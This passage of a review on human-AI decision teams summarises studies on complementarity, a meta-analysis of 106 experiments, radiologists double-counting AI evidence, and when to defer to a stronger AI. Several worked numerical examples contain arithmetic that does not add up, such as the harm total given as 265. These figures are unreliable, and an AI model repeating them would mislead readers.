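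Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law-school logic questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants had achieved complementarity, but only a small part of what was possible. They accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of their loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, and explanations did not significantly reduce it.

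In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could gain very little from the participants' answers. Participants were better at choosing between the AI's answers and their own when they were told its accuracy than when they were shown a heatmap of influential words.

These estimates depend on how much an ideal decision-maker could know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let this decision-maker learn from the same data they used to score it, so it could exploit chance patterns. This overstates the possible gain, although they report that a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

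### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. To be included, an experiment had to measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. For example, if participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than its better member.

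| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was the better partner | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
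| The same, where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the better partner alone would have outperformed the team. People's gain from AI may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. They found no such signs for complementarity. Individual results varied widely, and neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average.

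Results differed most between experiments where the person was better at the task and those where the AI was. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This may be true, but a general preference for one's own answer could produce the same contrast. Suppose there are 50 disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right, and people switch to the AI's answer in 40% of those where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong.

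- If the AI is right in 30 of them, people end up right in 12 + 16 = 28, which is 2 fewer than the AI.
- If the AI is right in only 20, people end up right in 8 + 24 = 32, which is 2 more than they would have managed alone.

People recognise bad advice equally well whether or not they are the stronger partner. But their preference for their own answer harms their decisions much less when they are the stronger one.

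The experiments are also a limited guide to present-day AI because they ended in mid-2023, and AI has since become much more capable. If the same pattern holds, there are now more tasks on which the AI is stronger than the person and the team does worse than the AI alone. The sample also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, which are among the best reasons to form a team.

### Open-ended work and language models

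Only about 10% of the effects came from tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images. The average effect for these tasks was positive but not significantly different from zero, though it was significantly better than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. Writing a report or making a picture usually combines a part that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can do, so the partners can divide the task. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

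Later research on language models often omits the comparison with AI alone that is needed to test whether a team beats its better member. Qi and Wang cite experiments in which AI made customer-service agents, writers and software developers more productive. These gains over unaided workers show augmentation, but the AI might have done as well without the worker.

Qi and Wang cite Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with management consultants, in its 2026 version, as evidence that AI assistance can harm performance when a task lies beyond what the AI does well or when workers misjudge the tool. An average over all of a consultant's tasks could hide this harm.

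Results can also depend on what researchers measure. Qi and Wang describe a 2026 study in which AI made customer-service chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings. They also cite a clearer success in demand planning, where a well-designed process for combining people and machines outperformed both the machine alone and the usual practice of letting planners adjust the machine's forecasts.

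### Radiologists with AI predictions

Most of these experiments used people with no special expertise. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), instead recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospital. The radiologists saw the X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray.

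Some radiologists diagnosed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The researchers judged every diagnosis against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve diagnoses. The comparison may favour the history because the five specialists had seen it too, but the history also gave the radiologists information that the AI lacked.

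Extra information should not harm someone who uses it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore examined how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, and found that two mistakes together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

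A simplified version of their formula shows how these mistakes interact:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should change the odds, and b is the weight the radiologist gives it. If b is below 1, she underuses the AI.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before any examination. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 80%. But the patient's history divides the odds by 6, so the radiologist arrives at odds of 4 to 6, or 40%. The AI's estimate of 80% is based only on the shadow, which she has already counted, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats the estimate as new evidence and gives it full weight, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 73%. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies them by 2 and reaches 57%, so counting the shadow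 twice still leads her to think the disease is more likely than not.

Giving good independent evidence too little weight cannot do this kind of harm, because the person still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI assistance always helps in that case. The assistance can do damage when a person counts the same evidence twice, as in Kong and colleagues' model.

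They recommend sending most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and far fewer to a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. The experiment used a 2019 algorithm, so the best division of cases may be different with a newer one.

### Three reasons why teams fall short

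A wrong mental model of the AI is one possible reason for these disappointing results. In the radiology experiment, though, a low opinion of the AI's overall accuracy probably explains little. Before they started, participants read about the AI's performance and saw its output for fifty example patients. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

The radiologists may have misunderstood what the AI's predictions added to their own reading, even though the instructions said that the AI used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong mental model, and the remedy depends on which it was. A radiologist who believes that the AI detects something she cannot see needs better information about it. If she knows that the AI uses the same evidence she does, but counts that evidence twice anyway, she may do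 better without seeing its prediction.

People may also misjudge their own accuracy. In the hotel-review task, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 69% of their disagreements. But a person who knew the AI's exact accuracy and believed her own was 80% would put the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement at only 40%. She would keep all her own answers and score 55%, when she could have scored 73% by accepting the AI's.

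*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures such misjudgment as the number of answers a person thinks she got right minus the number she actually got right, so someone who estimates 12 and got 9 scores +3. The study concludes that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. Similarly, in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, people who thought more highly of their own ability departed further from the AI's ratings.

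The third reason is that people misweight evidence, and the radiology experiment provides the best support for this. Misweighting can be hard to separate from overconfidence, because a person who overrates her own judgment will also give the AI's too little weight.

Guo and colleagues' two kinds of loss help narrow down the cause. People who merely overrate their general ability will follow the AI too seldom, which produces reliance loss. In the logic questions, people followed it slightly too often, and most of their lost accuracy came from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. General overconfidence therefore cannot be the main explanation there. People may instead have misjudged where the AI errs, or which questions they themselves had got wrong. None of these experiments measured all three causes in the same people, so it is not yet known how much of a typical shortfall each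 one explains.

### When to defer to a stronger AI

When an AI is usually more accurate than the person working with it, the person may do better to accept its answers. Schemmer and colleagues argue that a person who is less accurate on average should always follow the AI if its errors are random and nobody can detect them. The meta-analysis also supports deferring to the AI on many of the tasks studied. Where the AI was stronger, teams did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone, so on the measures used, people would on average have done better by deferring.

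An AI that is stronger on average may still be weaker in cases that a person can recognise. The doctor in the 100-patient example got 69 right with her actual habits. She would get 70 right by always deferring and 78 by deferring only for patients with one illness. She should therefore always defer until she has learned where the classifier is weak, and then defer only in the other cases.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 45 of them cause 1 unit of harm each while the other five cause 100 each, for a total of 545. A doctor who reviews its decisions catches three of the serious errors but introduces 20 new 1-unit errors. Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 93.3%, and total harm falls to 265.

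This benefit depends on the doctor continuing to look for errors. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which finds that motivating people to stay vigilant can become harder as an AI becomes more reliable. A doctor in charge of an excellent classifier may accept everything it outputs, and the hospital would then be paying for her time without gaining any accuracy over the classifier alone.

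Dividing the cases between the person and the AI in advance would mean the person didn't have to second-guess the AI on every case. The radiology results favour this approach, but there is little direct evidence for it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI beforehand. The average effect in those three was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with either a substantial gain or a substantial loss.
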